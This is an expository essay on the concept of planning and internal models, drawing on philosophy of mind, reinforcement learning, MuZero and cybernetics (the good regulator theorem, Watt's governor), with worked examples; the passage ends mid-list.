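# What planning is, and what makes part of a system an internal model

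## What planning is and how it differs from reacting

Planning is choosing an action by using an internal model to work out what the available actions would lead to. For example, a driver plans when she pictures the bridge at rush hour and takes the tunnel instead. If she takes the tunnel out of habit, she is reacting, even though she may get home at the same time. In reactive behaviour, the present situation triggers an action through a built-in or learned link, and no part of the process works out an outcome. Nearly everyone would accept a loose definition of an internal model as a part of a system that stands in for how something else behaves. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what more such a part must do, so they also disagree about which animals and machines plan.

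### Trying actions out in a model

Accounts of planning usually start with *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), in which the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives, choose the best and respond to situations before they arise. Craik took the idea from engineering, where calculating whether a bridge will bear a train is cheaper than building the bridge and sending a train across. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does. Craik called what the machine and the tide have in common a "relation-structure", meaning that the machine works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter at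 the moment.

This view was unfashionable at the time. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* (Williams, 2018) recounts that the behaviourists who then dominated psychology explained behaviour by conditioning, without appealing to representations inside the head. Williams defends Craik's picture of models that resemble their targets in structure and serve mainly to predict. But prediction alone is not planning. The tide predictor is a model by Craik's definition, but it does not choose anything. A predictor becomes something that could plan when it also models what Craik calls the organism's "own possible actions".

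In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett put the idea in an evolutionary setting, ranking creatures by where their trial and error happens. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, which natural selection tests. Skinnerian creatures try actions in the world and repeat the ones that are rewarded. Popperian creatures reject the worst actions before performing them. They are named after Karl Popper, who said this lets their hypotheses die in their stead. Dennett argued that this requires an inner filter containing a lot of information about the outside world, but not a replica of it. For example, a mental model of a stove need not be hot enough to burn a model finger, and pilots who had only read a book about emergencies would still fly better than pilots who learned by crashing.

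Hector Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, divides machines in much the same way. A programmer can hardwire the response, as when an office robot backs up whenever it comes too close to a wall. The machine can learn its responses, by trial and error or from examples. Or it can compute the action from a model of the situation, the actions and the goals, and Geffner counts only this as planning. He adds that a machine that learns its *model* also counts as a planner, since it must still use the model to select an action. So a planner may have learned everything it stores, but it stores a description of what actions do rather than a list of responses.

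Dennett's standard for the inner filter is low enough that fish and many invertebrates meet it. One of his examples is a rat that eats a new food, receives a drug that makes it vomit, and afterwards avoids anything that looks and smells like that food. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks that Dennett mishandles his own hierarchy here. If any filtering by past experience is enough, an animal qualifies through classical conditioning alone, just by learning that one event predicts another. Godfrey-Smith requires an internal assessor of consequences and trials that the animal can run offline, without performing the action. People meet this standard, and some mammals and birds might.

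An example Godfrey-Smith borrows from comparative psychology shows what the stricter reading adds. An animal sees the wind shake a branch, and fruit falls. It may learn to expect fruit when the wind blows, which is useful, but it still has to wait for wind. To see that it could shake the branch itself, it must get from "this follows that" to "this would follow if I did that". In an experiment built on this pattern, two-year-old children made the step and New Caledonian crows did not. Dennett later moved some way towards his critic. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls his creatures deliberate caricatures and puts the sick rat somewhere in between. Its aversion has a Popperian rationale but is a crude substitute for a better model, and experimenters can easily trick it. The stricter reading seems more useful, because the lax one puts nearly every animal that learns in the same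 category as a chess player.

Successful, apparently purposeful behaviour isn't necessarily planned either. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in *Automated Planning and Acting*, a textbook on planning in AI, describe a bird that moves its eyes, head and body to keep a target in view. They class this behaviour as more reactive than deliberative, although it has a purpose and takes precise coordination. They contrast it with a bird that bends a wire into a hook to fetch food, and with one that drops stones into a pitcher until a floating worm comes within reach. A driverless train does its job with hardly any deliberation of its own, because its designers did the deliberating in advance. Ghallab and colleagues also note that learning can turn a deliberate procedure into a low-level routine, so a movement that was once planned may become reactive.

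*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 cognitive science review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, defines planning as deciding by mentally simulating the future consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. No one meets this definition literally, because there are too many possibilities to simulate. With K options at each of N steps, there are K to the power N sequences, so three options over ten steps give 59,049. In Geffner's larger examples, a problem described by 30 yes-or-no variables can have more than a billion states, and with 100 variables, a machine generating ten million states a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to list them all. Real planners, human or artificial, look at a few promising branches and estimate the rest. A workable definition therefore has to count a system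 as planning when it compares some candidate actions, even if it never considers most of the options and chooses badly.

### Plans as commitments

Philosophers of action often use "plan" in a different sense. For Michael Bratman, a plan is a commitment. A woman who has settled on visiting her sister on Saturday stops asking whether to go and considers which train to take, and she turns down an invitation that would clash. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) brought this idea into AI with an architecture for agents with limited resources that represents their beliefs, desires and intentions fairly directly. An agent can plan in either sense without planning in the other. The woman may have committed herself on impulse, without working out any outcomes, and a chess program can search thousands of continuations without committing to anything beyond the next move.

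*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised conference abstract from 2026, draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, to criticise two of Bratman's claims. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. The second is that forming an intention turns thought from ends to means. The abstract argues that planning is simulating the outcomes of future decisions in a model of the environment. On this view, the simulation is also deliberation, so an intention cannot come after deliberation but before planning, and the same calculation selects ends and means together.

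Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Whatever we call the simulation, an agent with limited time still needs something to keep it from simulating the Saturday trip again every hour, and Bratman's intentions do this. The point about ends and means is stronger, because the formula for a model-based value includes the worth of a destination only in combination with an action that might lead there.

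### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also offers a precise way to state the difference between planning and reacting. A *state* is the situation an agent is in, such as standing at the entrance of a maze. An *action* is something the agent can do there. A *reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is, and a *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These four make up a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a purely reactive system needs only a policy.

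An agent can acquire a good policy in two ways. In *model-free* learning it stores only how good its actions have proved. Each action in each state gets a *cached value*, a number for how well that action has paid, kept without a record of why. In *model-based* learning the agent stores predictions of where actions lead and what reward they bring, and it calculates the value of an action from those predictions:

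Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The sum runs over every possible next state s′. P is the probability of reaching that state, R is the reward for getting there, and V is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. Many versions multiply V by a number slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the model-based calculation is slow and takes a lot of computation but can find a good action even in a state the agent has never met, whereas the model-free method is fast but depends on past experience.

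### Two corridors

Suppose an animal can leave a start point by corridor A, which leads to a room with 4 food pellets, or by corridor B, which leads to a room with 6. After many trips it reliably takes B. An experimenter then carries it directly into B's room, lets it find the room empty, and returns it to the start.

A planner switches to corridor A at once, because it predicts a reward of 4 from A and its model still links corridor B to the room where it now predicts 0. (This assumes that its model takes the room to stay empty.) A cached-value learner takes B again. It found the room empty without having chosen corridor B, so its stored value for that choice is still 6. That value changes only when the learner makes the trip through B. If each trip moves the value one fifth of the way towards the reward received, it falls to 4.8 after the first trip, which is still more than 4, and to 3.84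 after the second, so the learner then switches to A.

| Moment | Cached value of B | Cached-value learner takes | Model-based value of B | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 6 | B | 6 | B |
| After the visit to the empty room | 6 | B | 0 | A |
| After one wasted trip | 4.8 | B | 0 | A |
| After a second wasted trip | 3.84 | A | 0 | A |

The number of wasted trips depends on the learning rate. A learner that moved its value more than a third of the way each time would make only one. No learning rate reduces the number to zero, so the first choice after the visit is the one to watch. An animal that switches quickly, but only after a wasted trip, may just be a fast learner.

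A change in transition probabilities can alter a planner's choice, just as a change in rewards can. If the 6 pellets are back in B but the animal learns that the door at the end of corridor B now jams half the time, the planner's value for B becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. This is less than the 4 pellets in A, so the animal switches to A even though neither room has changed.

Even a switch on the first choice does not rule out every rival explanation. If corridor B smells like the room at its end, the animal may simply have come to dislike the smell, much as Dennett's rat came to dislike a food. Experimenters can control for that, but a successor representation is harder to rule out. This is a stored summary of which states usually follow a given state, and it would also produce the switch without step-by-step simulation.

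The simulation doesn't have to happen at the junction, either. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people also run such computations when they receive a reward and when they rest between trials, and they describe proposals in which the model-free system learns from what the model-based one computes. An animal that worked this way could simulate the trip down corridor B while resting, lower the corridor's cached value, and then look up that value when it next has to choose. An observer who examined only the moment of choice would think the animal was acting from habit, even though it had used a model to compute the value.

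### Five conditions

Behaviour in a single test doesn't settle whether a system is planning, so accounts of planning also cover what happens inside it. Their requirements can be summarised as five conditions.

- *Correspondence* holds when relations among the states of the inner part match relations in the thing modelled. This is Craik's relation-structure, and Williams makes it central.
- *Consequence content* means that the part specifies what would follow if the system took a given action. Godfrey-Smith's demand for a consequence-assessor comes to this, and in Geffner's formal account a function from each state and action to the resulting state supplies it.
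- *Offline use* means that the system can run the part on situations or actions that are not present. Godfrey-Smith insists on it, and so does the reinforcement-learning abstract.
- *Causal use* means that changing the part changes which action the system selects, in the way the part's content predicts. Dennett comes close to it when he asks for information in a form that can actually do the preselecting. Williams needs it too, since he explains an organism's success by the accuracy of its models.
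- *Comparison* requires the system to weigh the predicted outcomes of at least two candidate actions before it takes one. Craik's organism does this when it concludes which alternative is best, and the definition given by Kuperwajs and colleagues makes it explicit.

No single account requires all five. Craik's definition of a model requires only correspondence, and he introduces the rest when he describes what an organism could do with a model. The definition from Kuperwajs and colleagues mentions simulation and selection but not structural resemblance, which some philosophers consider irrelevant.

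Some conditions also exclude more than others. The cached-value learner in the two corridors meets a weak version of correspondence, since its two numbers are in the same order as the sizes of the two heaps of pellets. It even compares those numbers before it sets off. But it has no record that corridor B leads to the room it has just seen empty. In this example, the planner differs from the cached-value learner mainly in consequence content, and a theory based on correspondence alone would have trouble telling them apart.

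### Reading a system and changing it

Researchers have to look inside the system to check these conditions, which they do in two main ways. In *decoding*, they record the activity of neurons or of an artificial network and fit a classifier, often called a probe, to extract a piece of information from it. In an *intervention*, they change the activity and observe whether behaviour changes as predicted.

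Decoding is the weaker evidence. Suppose a probe can determine whether B's room is empty from recordings of the animal's brain activity at the start point. The recorded activity then contains that information, but the brain might use it only to set walking speed, or not use it at all. A powerful enough probe can also work out the answer by combining pieces of information that the brain never combines. Similar doubts apply to real recordings. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe work in which decoded activity in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, sweeps ahead along the possible paths while the rat pauses at a junction. The sweeps correspond closely to where the rat then goes. We would expect this if the rat were planning, but also if it had already chosen a path by other means and the sweeps merely followed from that choice.

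An intervention addresses the doubt directly. If an experimenter switched the relevant activity from "B is empty" to "B is full" and the animal then turned into corridor B, that would show that its choice depends on that activity. The change has to be specific, because damage that leaves the animal wandering at random shows that the damaged part matters for behaviour without showing what it represents. If the intervention doesn't change the animal's choice, the result is ambiguous, since the brain may hold the same information elsewhere.

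Even a clean success may not be evidence of planning, because a model-free learner will also turn into corridor A if its cached value for A is raised. A better test changes the animal's internal link between action and outcome, which a model-free learner doesn't have. Starting again with 4 pellets in A's room and 6 in B's, we could alter the animal's inner record so that corridor A leads to B's room and corridor B to A's. A planner should then take A, although its estimates of the two rooms have not changed.

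### What depends on the answer

Whether a system plans matters beyond psychology because planning appears on lists of the features of agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) name seven capacities that make up agency, the fifth of which is planning and self-monitoring. They treat all seven as matters of degree. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on the reef, and they are willing to call it a modest sort of agent. A system that failed the test for planning would therefore be less of an agent, but could still be one. Agency also figures in some arguments about AI consciousness and moral standing, including those of Butlin and colleagues (2025) and Long and colleagues (2024). Proof that a machine plans would supply only one of the premises those arguments need, and Chai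 and Railton see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have experiences.

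## Programs built to plan: a transition table and MuZero

Some programs plan by almost anyone's definition, because a programmer wrote the planning in. They are useful for studying which feature makes part of a system a model, since anyone can read the code and see what each part does. The simplest kind stores a table of which state follows each action and searches it. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, also searches, but it learned its model, which need not look much like the games it plays.

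### Searching a transition table

Suppose a program has to direct a passenger across London by Underground. Its states are stations, its actions are trains to the next stop, and these six rows are part of its table:

| Station | Train | Next station |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Victoria line north | Green Park |
| Victoria | District line east | St James's Park |
| Green Park | Victoria line north | Oxford Circus |
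| Green Park | Jubilee line south | Westminster |
| St James's Park | District line east | Westminster |
| Westminster | Jubilee line north | Green Park |

The passenger is at Victoria and wants to reach Oxford Circus. With breadth-first search, the program examines everything one stop away, then everything two stops away, and so on:

1. It puts Victoria on a list of stations to examine.
2. It takes Victoria off the list and looks up its rows, which give Green Park and St James's Park. Neither is the goal, so it adds both to the list, each with a note of the station and train that led there.
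3. It takes Green Park off the list and looks up its rows, which give Oxford Circus and Westminster. Oxford Circus is the goal, so the search stops.
4. It follows the notes back from Oxford Circus to Green Park and from there to Victoria, and picks the first train on that route, the Victoria line north.

The program never lists a station twice, which keeps it from going round in circles. It never finishes exploring the route through St James's Park and doesn't need to, because a search that moves outwards one stop at a time finds a shortest route first.

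If the Victoria line north from Victoria closes and someone deletes that row, the same search finds a route to Oxford Circus through St James's Park, Westminster and Green Park. The program then sends the passenger to the District line, although it has never tried that journey. If trains are unreliable or some destinations are better than others, the rows also need probabilities and rewards. The program can then calculate the value of each train with the model-based formula for Q.

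The table gives the result of each action, the program can consult it about stations where the passenger isn't, and editing a row changes the program's choice in the way one would predict from the row's new content. Correspondence is the only one of the five conditions open to dispute here, and the leading philosophical account of models is based on it.

### Models as structural representations

On that account, a model is a structural representation, in which relations among the parts stand for relations among the things represented. The London Underground map, for example, shows which stations are next to each other on each line, even though its distances are badly wrong.

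The mathematical version uses a function f that pairs each part of the representation with something in the world. If R_A is a relation among the parts and R_B is a relation among the things, the structures match when

a1 stands in R_A to a2 exactly when f(a1) stands in R_B to f(a2).

Such a function is a *homomorphism*. On the map, a1 and a2 are two station marks, and R_A holds when a coloured line joins them with no other mark between them. R_B holds when two stations are one stop apart. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, adopts a looser version from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, in which only some of the parts and some of the relations have to match, so a sketchy or distorted map can still qualify.

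Matches of this kind are very common, so defenders of the account add that the system must use the relations. Honeybee dances illustrate the need for this condition. A bee that has found flowers dances in the hive, and the waggling part of her dance lasts longer the further away the flowers are. One dance's waggling therefore lasts longer than another's exactly when its flowers are further away, which satisfies the formula. But a bee that follows a dance flies to the place that dance indicates. Unless she compares it with other dances, the relation between dances plays no part in what she does.

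Nicholas Shea makes the same distinction in his reply to critics of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Some property of each sign in what Godfrey-Smith calls an organised sign system varies systematically with what the sign represents. In a structural representation, the relation *between* the signs also represents something. By this test the dance is only an organised sign system, but the Underground map is a structural representation for a traveller who uses the lines between stations to trace a route.

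In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) explain that using a similarity means that the similarity has to be a cause of success. The traveller would do worse if someone made the map less like the network, and better if someone made it more like the network. They expect greater similarity to help only up to a point, because a very detailed map takes too long to consult and a model that fits past data too closely predicts badly.

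William Ramsey, another defender of the structural view, borrowed a toy example from Robert Cummins that shows the difference between using a map and planning. A car has an S-shaped groove inside it, and a rudder that runs along the groove turns the wheels as the car moves. The car gets round an S-shaped track without sensing it, and would crash if the groove had a different shape. The groove is a structural representation on which the car's success depends, but the car doesn't plan, because it never evaluates any other way of driving. Gładziejewski then imagines an improved car that does plan. It contains a miniature of itself, along with miniature tracks and grooves, so it can try several grooves before it sets off and keep the one that works. As with Craik's tide predictor, structural resemblance alone doesn't amount to planning. This isn't an objection to the structural view, which its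 defenders offer as an account of representation.

Morgan (2013) raises a more damaging objection, arguing that structural representations do the same job as mere detectors. For example, the needle of a fuel gauge stands higher exactly when there is more fuel in the tank, so its positions have the required structure, but it only responds to the tank. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that a detector is purely reactive, whereas a structural representation lets the system control its behaviour from within. This distinction is reasonable, although it depends on how the system uses the representation as well as on the representation's structure.

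### Butlin's case for content

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021), in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format*, asks what makes something a model "as opposed to a mere representation". Philosophers mostly answer that models have a particular format, the structural kind just described. Butlin instead draws on recent work in artificial intelligence to argue that models differ from other representations in what they represent, their content. The transition table is one model whose format is not structural.

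The table contains the same facts as the corresponding part of the Underground map, but as separate entries. The order of the rows carries no information about the network, so the program would still recommend an equally short route if someone shuffled them. Even so, AI researchers readily call the table a model, and the program plans with it.

Comparing the transition table with two other kinds of table strengthens the argument. A policy table would pair Victoria with "Victoria line north". A table of cached values would pair Victoria and that train with a number, such as 0.9. All three are columns of entries that a program looks up, but only the transition table lets the program work out where a train would take the passenger, because its last column gives the station the train goes to rather than an action or a value. The causal test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose also gives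 no reason to prefer the map to the table. If one row in ten were wrong, passengers would get lost more often, just as they would with a misprinted map.

If the table's layout is enough to make it a structural representation, format no longer distinguishes models from much else. Someone who distinguishes models by their format could argue that the layout is enough, because Green Park stands to the right of Victoria in some row exactly when a train leads from Victoria to Green Park, and the search uses this fact. But the names in the sentence "Victoria leads to Green Park" also stand in a suitable relation, so any list of true sentences of this form would be a structural representation too.

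Shea's critic Elisabeth Camp described several ways in which place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, might guide the animal. In one, the brain stores a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved. Shea compares each entry to a little sentence and agrees that the list is not a structural representation.

The best reply to Butlin comes from Shea's discussion of another of Camp's possibilities, in which the brain calculates a route by letting place cells activate one another in a chain and treats the time each step takes as a measure of how close two places are. Shea counts the chain as a structural representation because the brain uses the relation between the cells in the same way from one chain to the next. He agrees with Camp that it is still not a map, which would have to represent the whole layout at once. The search program similarly builds the chain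 Victoria, Green Park, Oxford Circus. The entries are in the same order as the stations on the journey, and the program relies on that order to trace the route back to its first train. So planning may require structural representations after all, in the search's working memory even if not in the stored table.

This seems right about the search, but it doesn't show that the format view is right about the table. A program that strung station names together at random would produce useless chains in the same format. A chain predicts a journey only because each link comes from a row that specifies where a train goes. On balance, Butlin is right about the stored part, though the structural view describes fairly well what happens when a system uses it. Some of the dispute may also be verbal. Marco Facchin says the debate is confused because philosophers use "structural representation" for several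 different things.

### Pesonen's pragmatic view

Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues, more radically, that a model represents a target if it lets its user draw inferences about the target that are good enough for some purpose. On this view, neither structure nor accuracy makes something a model. Someone can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities lie, and it makes no sense to ask whether the pepper mill is *really* Kaunas. Scientific models often contain falsehoods. Ecologists get useful results from simple equations for predators and prey that omit most of what is true of the animals.

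Pesonen grants that a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure, but he denies that accuracy is part of what representing is. On this view, the Underground map and the table are equally good models for a passenger who wants a route, and the dispute about format matters much less.

Pesonen can exclude the policy table by counting only inferences that the system itself makes. Without that restriction, the pragmatic view could count too many things as internal models, because even a list of responses supports useful inferences. A person who read the table could infer that the Victoria line leads towards Oxford Circus, but the program that follows the policy doesn't infer this. Pesonen's distinction is also close to the one AI researchers make, since he contrasts learned links from a stimulus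 to an action with learned links from an action to its outcome. The pragmatic view therefore also relies on content when we apply it to planning.

### What MuZero learns

MuZero is a harder case because no one wrote its model. Its predecessor AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it had the rules. Its search used a simulator to get the exact result of each move it considered. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that MuZero has to learn a substitute for that simulator from experience. In results DeepMind published in 2020, MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and outperformed model-free programs on Atari video games.

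It consists of three learned functions, all of them neural networks:

- The *representation function*, h, turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, z = h(observation). The observation might be a board position or the last few frames of a video game, and the list is a *latent state*.
- The *dynamics function*, g, takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (z′, r) = g(z, a).
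- The *prediction function*, f, takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value: (p, v) = f(z). The policy gives each action a probability of being worth trying, and the value estimates the rewards still to come.

The dynamics function does the same job as the transition table, but uses lists of numbers instead of station names. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this design with a conventional simulator that predicts pixels. MuZero doesn't need a component that turns a latent state back into a board or a screen.

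He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how the functions learn. The training program takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first position with h, and applies g once for each action that MuZero actually took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one. It compares the predicted policy with how often the search had tried each action at that point in the game. The target for the value is the sum of the next few real rewards, plus the search's own estimate of what comes after them. Over K steps, the total error is

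error = Σ (policy error + value error + reward error), summed from step 0 to step K,

and training adjusts all three functions together to reduce it. No term in the sum compares a latent state with the real next position. The model of how the game unfolds has no target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and improves only in so far as that helps to predict rewards, values and policies.

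### Searching the learned model

MuZero chooses its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Before each move it repeats four steps:

1. It starts at the latent state of the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each point the action with the highest score.
2. When it reaches an action it has not yet tried, it uses g to predict the reward and the next latent state, which it adds to the tree.
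3. It uses f to estimate the value of the new state and to suggest which actions to try from there.
4. It passes the predicted rewards and the estimated value back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every action on the way.

The score in step 1 is

Q(z, a) + c × p(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a).

Q is the average value of the action so far, p is the probability that the policy gives it, and c is a weight of about 1.25 in small searches. Suppose the search has tried move L eight times and move R once, with average values of 0.4 and 0.5, and the policy gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. L scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9, or about 0.69. R scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2, or about 1.06, so the search tries R. If the averages stayed the same, it would choose R four times in a row and then return to L. R would still have the higher average, but the search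 would have tried it five times by then, and the policy gives L a higher probability.

When the search ends, MuZero picks a real move at random, with odds that depend on how often the search visited each move. With the simplest setting, eight visits to L and five to R would make it play L about 62% of the time. A different setting makes it favour the most visited move more strongly.

This search clearly counts as planning, but what its model captures about the game is less clear.

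### Value equivalence

The usual answer is that MuZero's model only has to get values right. Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, develop this idea, which they had introduced a year earlier. Take a policy π and a function V that gives each state a value. For any state, we can calculate the expected reward of one step under π plus the value, according to V, of wherever that step leads. Write this sum as T(π, V), calculated with the real transitions, and as T̂(π, V), calculated with the model's. The model is *value equivalent* to the world for a set of policies and a set of value functions if

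T̂(π, V) = T(π, V)

in every state, for every π and V in those sets. (Discounting later rewards doesn't affect the idea.)

For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a red room half the time and a blue room the other half. Being in the red room is worth 10 and being in the blue room is worth 2, so the lever is worth 6. A model in which the lever always opens a grey room worth 6 is wrong about every pull, because there is no grey room. But an agent using this model to choose between the lever and another worth 5 would still choose correctly. If someone restocks the blue room so that it is worth 12, the lever becomes worth 11. Its value in the model is still 6, because the model was equivalent to the world only for the old value function.

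The more policies and value functions we include, the fewer models pass. Grimm and colleagues define *proper* value equivalence, which requires the model to give the true long-run value of every policy in the set. According to He and colleagues, the least demanding version that still guarantees the best possible plan covers every deterministic policy (one that leaves nothing to chance). Grimm and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of MuZero's training error sets an upper limit on how far the model falls short of proper value equivalence. This helps explain why the method works, but it doesn't establish how many policies a trained model evaluates correctly.

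### How well the model predicts under other policies

MuZero learns from its own play, so its model might go wrong on actions it would rarely take. He et al. tested this in three small environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. To measure the model's error for a given policy, they ran the policy from a sampled state, added up the real rewards over a limited number of steps, and compared the total with the model's prediction for the same actions.

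The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they became less accurate the further a policy was from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does, because a better policy has to differ from the current one. The policy term in the search score helps by steering the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more reliable. But this means the search explores unfamiliar actions least, even though some of them might be better than the agent's usual choices.

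He and colleagues speculate that the model may mainly provide a richer way of computing values and policies, rather than a simulator good enough to discover new strategies. Throughout training, however, their agents did substantially better with search than when acting on the policy function alone. Some of that gain could come from the value function, since the search uses it at the end of every path. An earlier study that they cite found that in most domains, search helped mainly during training and added little afterward, perhaps because the policy was already close to the best. He and colleagues also used much simpler tasks than Go or chess, so the limits they found may not apply to the agents that made MuZero famous.

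Theorists are still working out when this kind of learning succeeds. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies it in a standard problem from control theory, in which the system changes linearly, the observations are noisy and the costs are quadratic. This problem is far simpler than a video game, which makes proofs possible.

### How much of the world a model has to capture

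On the content view, MuZero's dynamics function is clearly part of a model, because it predicts the reward that an action would bring and a state from which further predictions follow. It fits Pesonen's view even better, since value equivalence is close to a mathematical definition of being adequate for a purpose. It fits the structural view less well. The order of the latent states in a search matches the order of the moves, as in Shea's chains, but training doesn't require different positions to have different latent states, or relations on the board to be preserved in the numbers that make up those states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such a model as deliberately misspecified, meaning that it is correct about values even where it is wrong about what the agent would observe.

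How much of the world a model must capture depends on which choices the system has to make with it, so a model that is good enough for one goal can fail when the goal changes. The transition table is easier to reuse for a new goal because its rows don't include one. If the passenger decides at Victoria that she would rather go to Westminster, the program can search the same six rows and send her via St James's Park or Green Park, since both routes take two stops. A MuZero agent that had earned rewards only for reaching Oxford Circus might have no latent state that distinguishes Westminster from any other wrong station, in which case it would have to learn the difference before it could plan the trip.

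## Thermostats, governors and general agents: whether success requires a model

We can find the models in the Underground program and in MuZero by reading the code. With most other systems, we see how well they perform before we know what is inside them. If some tasks were impossible without an internal model, we could infer that a system has one from its success at those tasks, without inspecting it. Several researchers claim to have proved results like this. Their proofs are mostly sound, but they use different definitions of a model and differ in how varied the tasks must be.

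### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, the system can be in various states, the regulator responds to each, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the outcome's unpredictability by its entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied.

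Suppose the weather can be mild, cold or freezing, and a heater can be off, low or high. The house stays at 20 °C if the heater is off in mild weather, low in cold weather and high in freezing weather. A regulator that always chooses these settings brings the entropy of the house's temperature to zero. Someone who saw only the heater's dial could work out the weather, and in this sense the regulator is a model of it.

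The theorem proves less than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only some good regulators. If a gas fire warms the house exactly as much as the heater's low setting, a regulator could toss a coin to choose between them on cold days and still regulate perfectly, even though the weather would no longer determine its response. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex, because a simpler one that always responds the same way to the same weather would work as well.

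The simpler regulator may not reflect the weather either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that its rule could assign the same action to every state. In a house so well insulated that it stays at 20 °C whatever the weather, the best regulator leaves the heater off all year, so you can't learn anything about the weather from the dial. The measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that kept the house at 5 °C every day would score as well as one that kept it at 20 °C.

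Even in the favourable case, the theorem establishes only that the regulator has a policy, which is all that a purely reactive system needs.

### Watt's governor

Opponents of internal models often cite the centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

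In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. The computational governor needs internal symbols for the speed and the target. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, and van Gelder argued that it has no representations either. He described the arms with an equation:

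θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes. The engine's speed depends in turn on the valve, and therefore on θ. At every moment, the angle and the speed each affect how the other is changing. Van Gelder thought "representation" was too simple a word for this relationship.

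He also observed that the angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily. When the arms hold a constant angle, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long then hang at about 39° when the spindle turns 48 times a minute, and at about 57° at 57 turns a minute. But when the speed changes, the arms lag behind and may overshoot, so the same angle can occur at different speeds.

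William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does stand for the speed. Watt put the arms there because he needed something that varied with the speed and could move the valve. The lag is not a serious difficulty for Bechtel. A thermometer just taken out of hot water also gives the wrong reading for a while, but it still represents temperature.

Bechtel seems right that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed, at least if a representation is just a stand-in that some other part uses. The arms meet the correspondence condition when the engine runs steadily. They also meet a simple version of causal use, because lifting them by hand would close the valve, just as excess engine speed does. But this doesn't bring the governor much closer to planning, because no part of it specifies what would happen if the valve opened further, and it cannot try out a setting before adopting it.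 It is like the fuel gauge in Morgan's objection to structural representations, except that its reading also controls a valve.

### Problems that need a stand-in

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that examples of this kind prove little about thinking in general, because the problems are not "representation-hungry". The environment supplies the signal whenever the system needs it. The governor doesn't need to store the engine's speed, since the engine is always turning the spindle. Clark and Toribio expected representations to be necessary when a system deals with things that are absent, or with things that belong together only at an abstract level.

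Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, adds planning to this list, using "planning" in Bratman's sense of forming and carrying out intentions. Suppose a woman decides to go on holiday in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. Something in her has to preserve that decision for months and guide her later choices of place and flight. Schlosser considers how one might explain this without representations:

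- She might respond directly to opportunities that she perceives, but the beach isn't in view when she books the flight.
- She might act from habit, but this could be her first such holiday.
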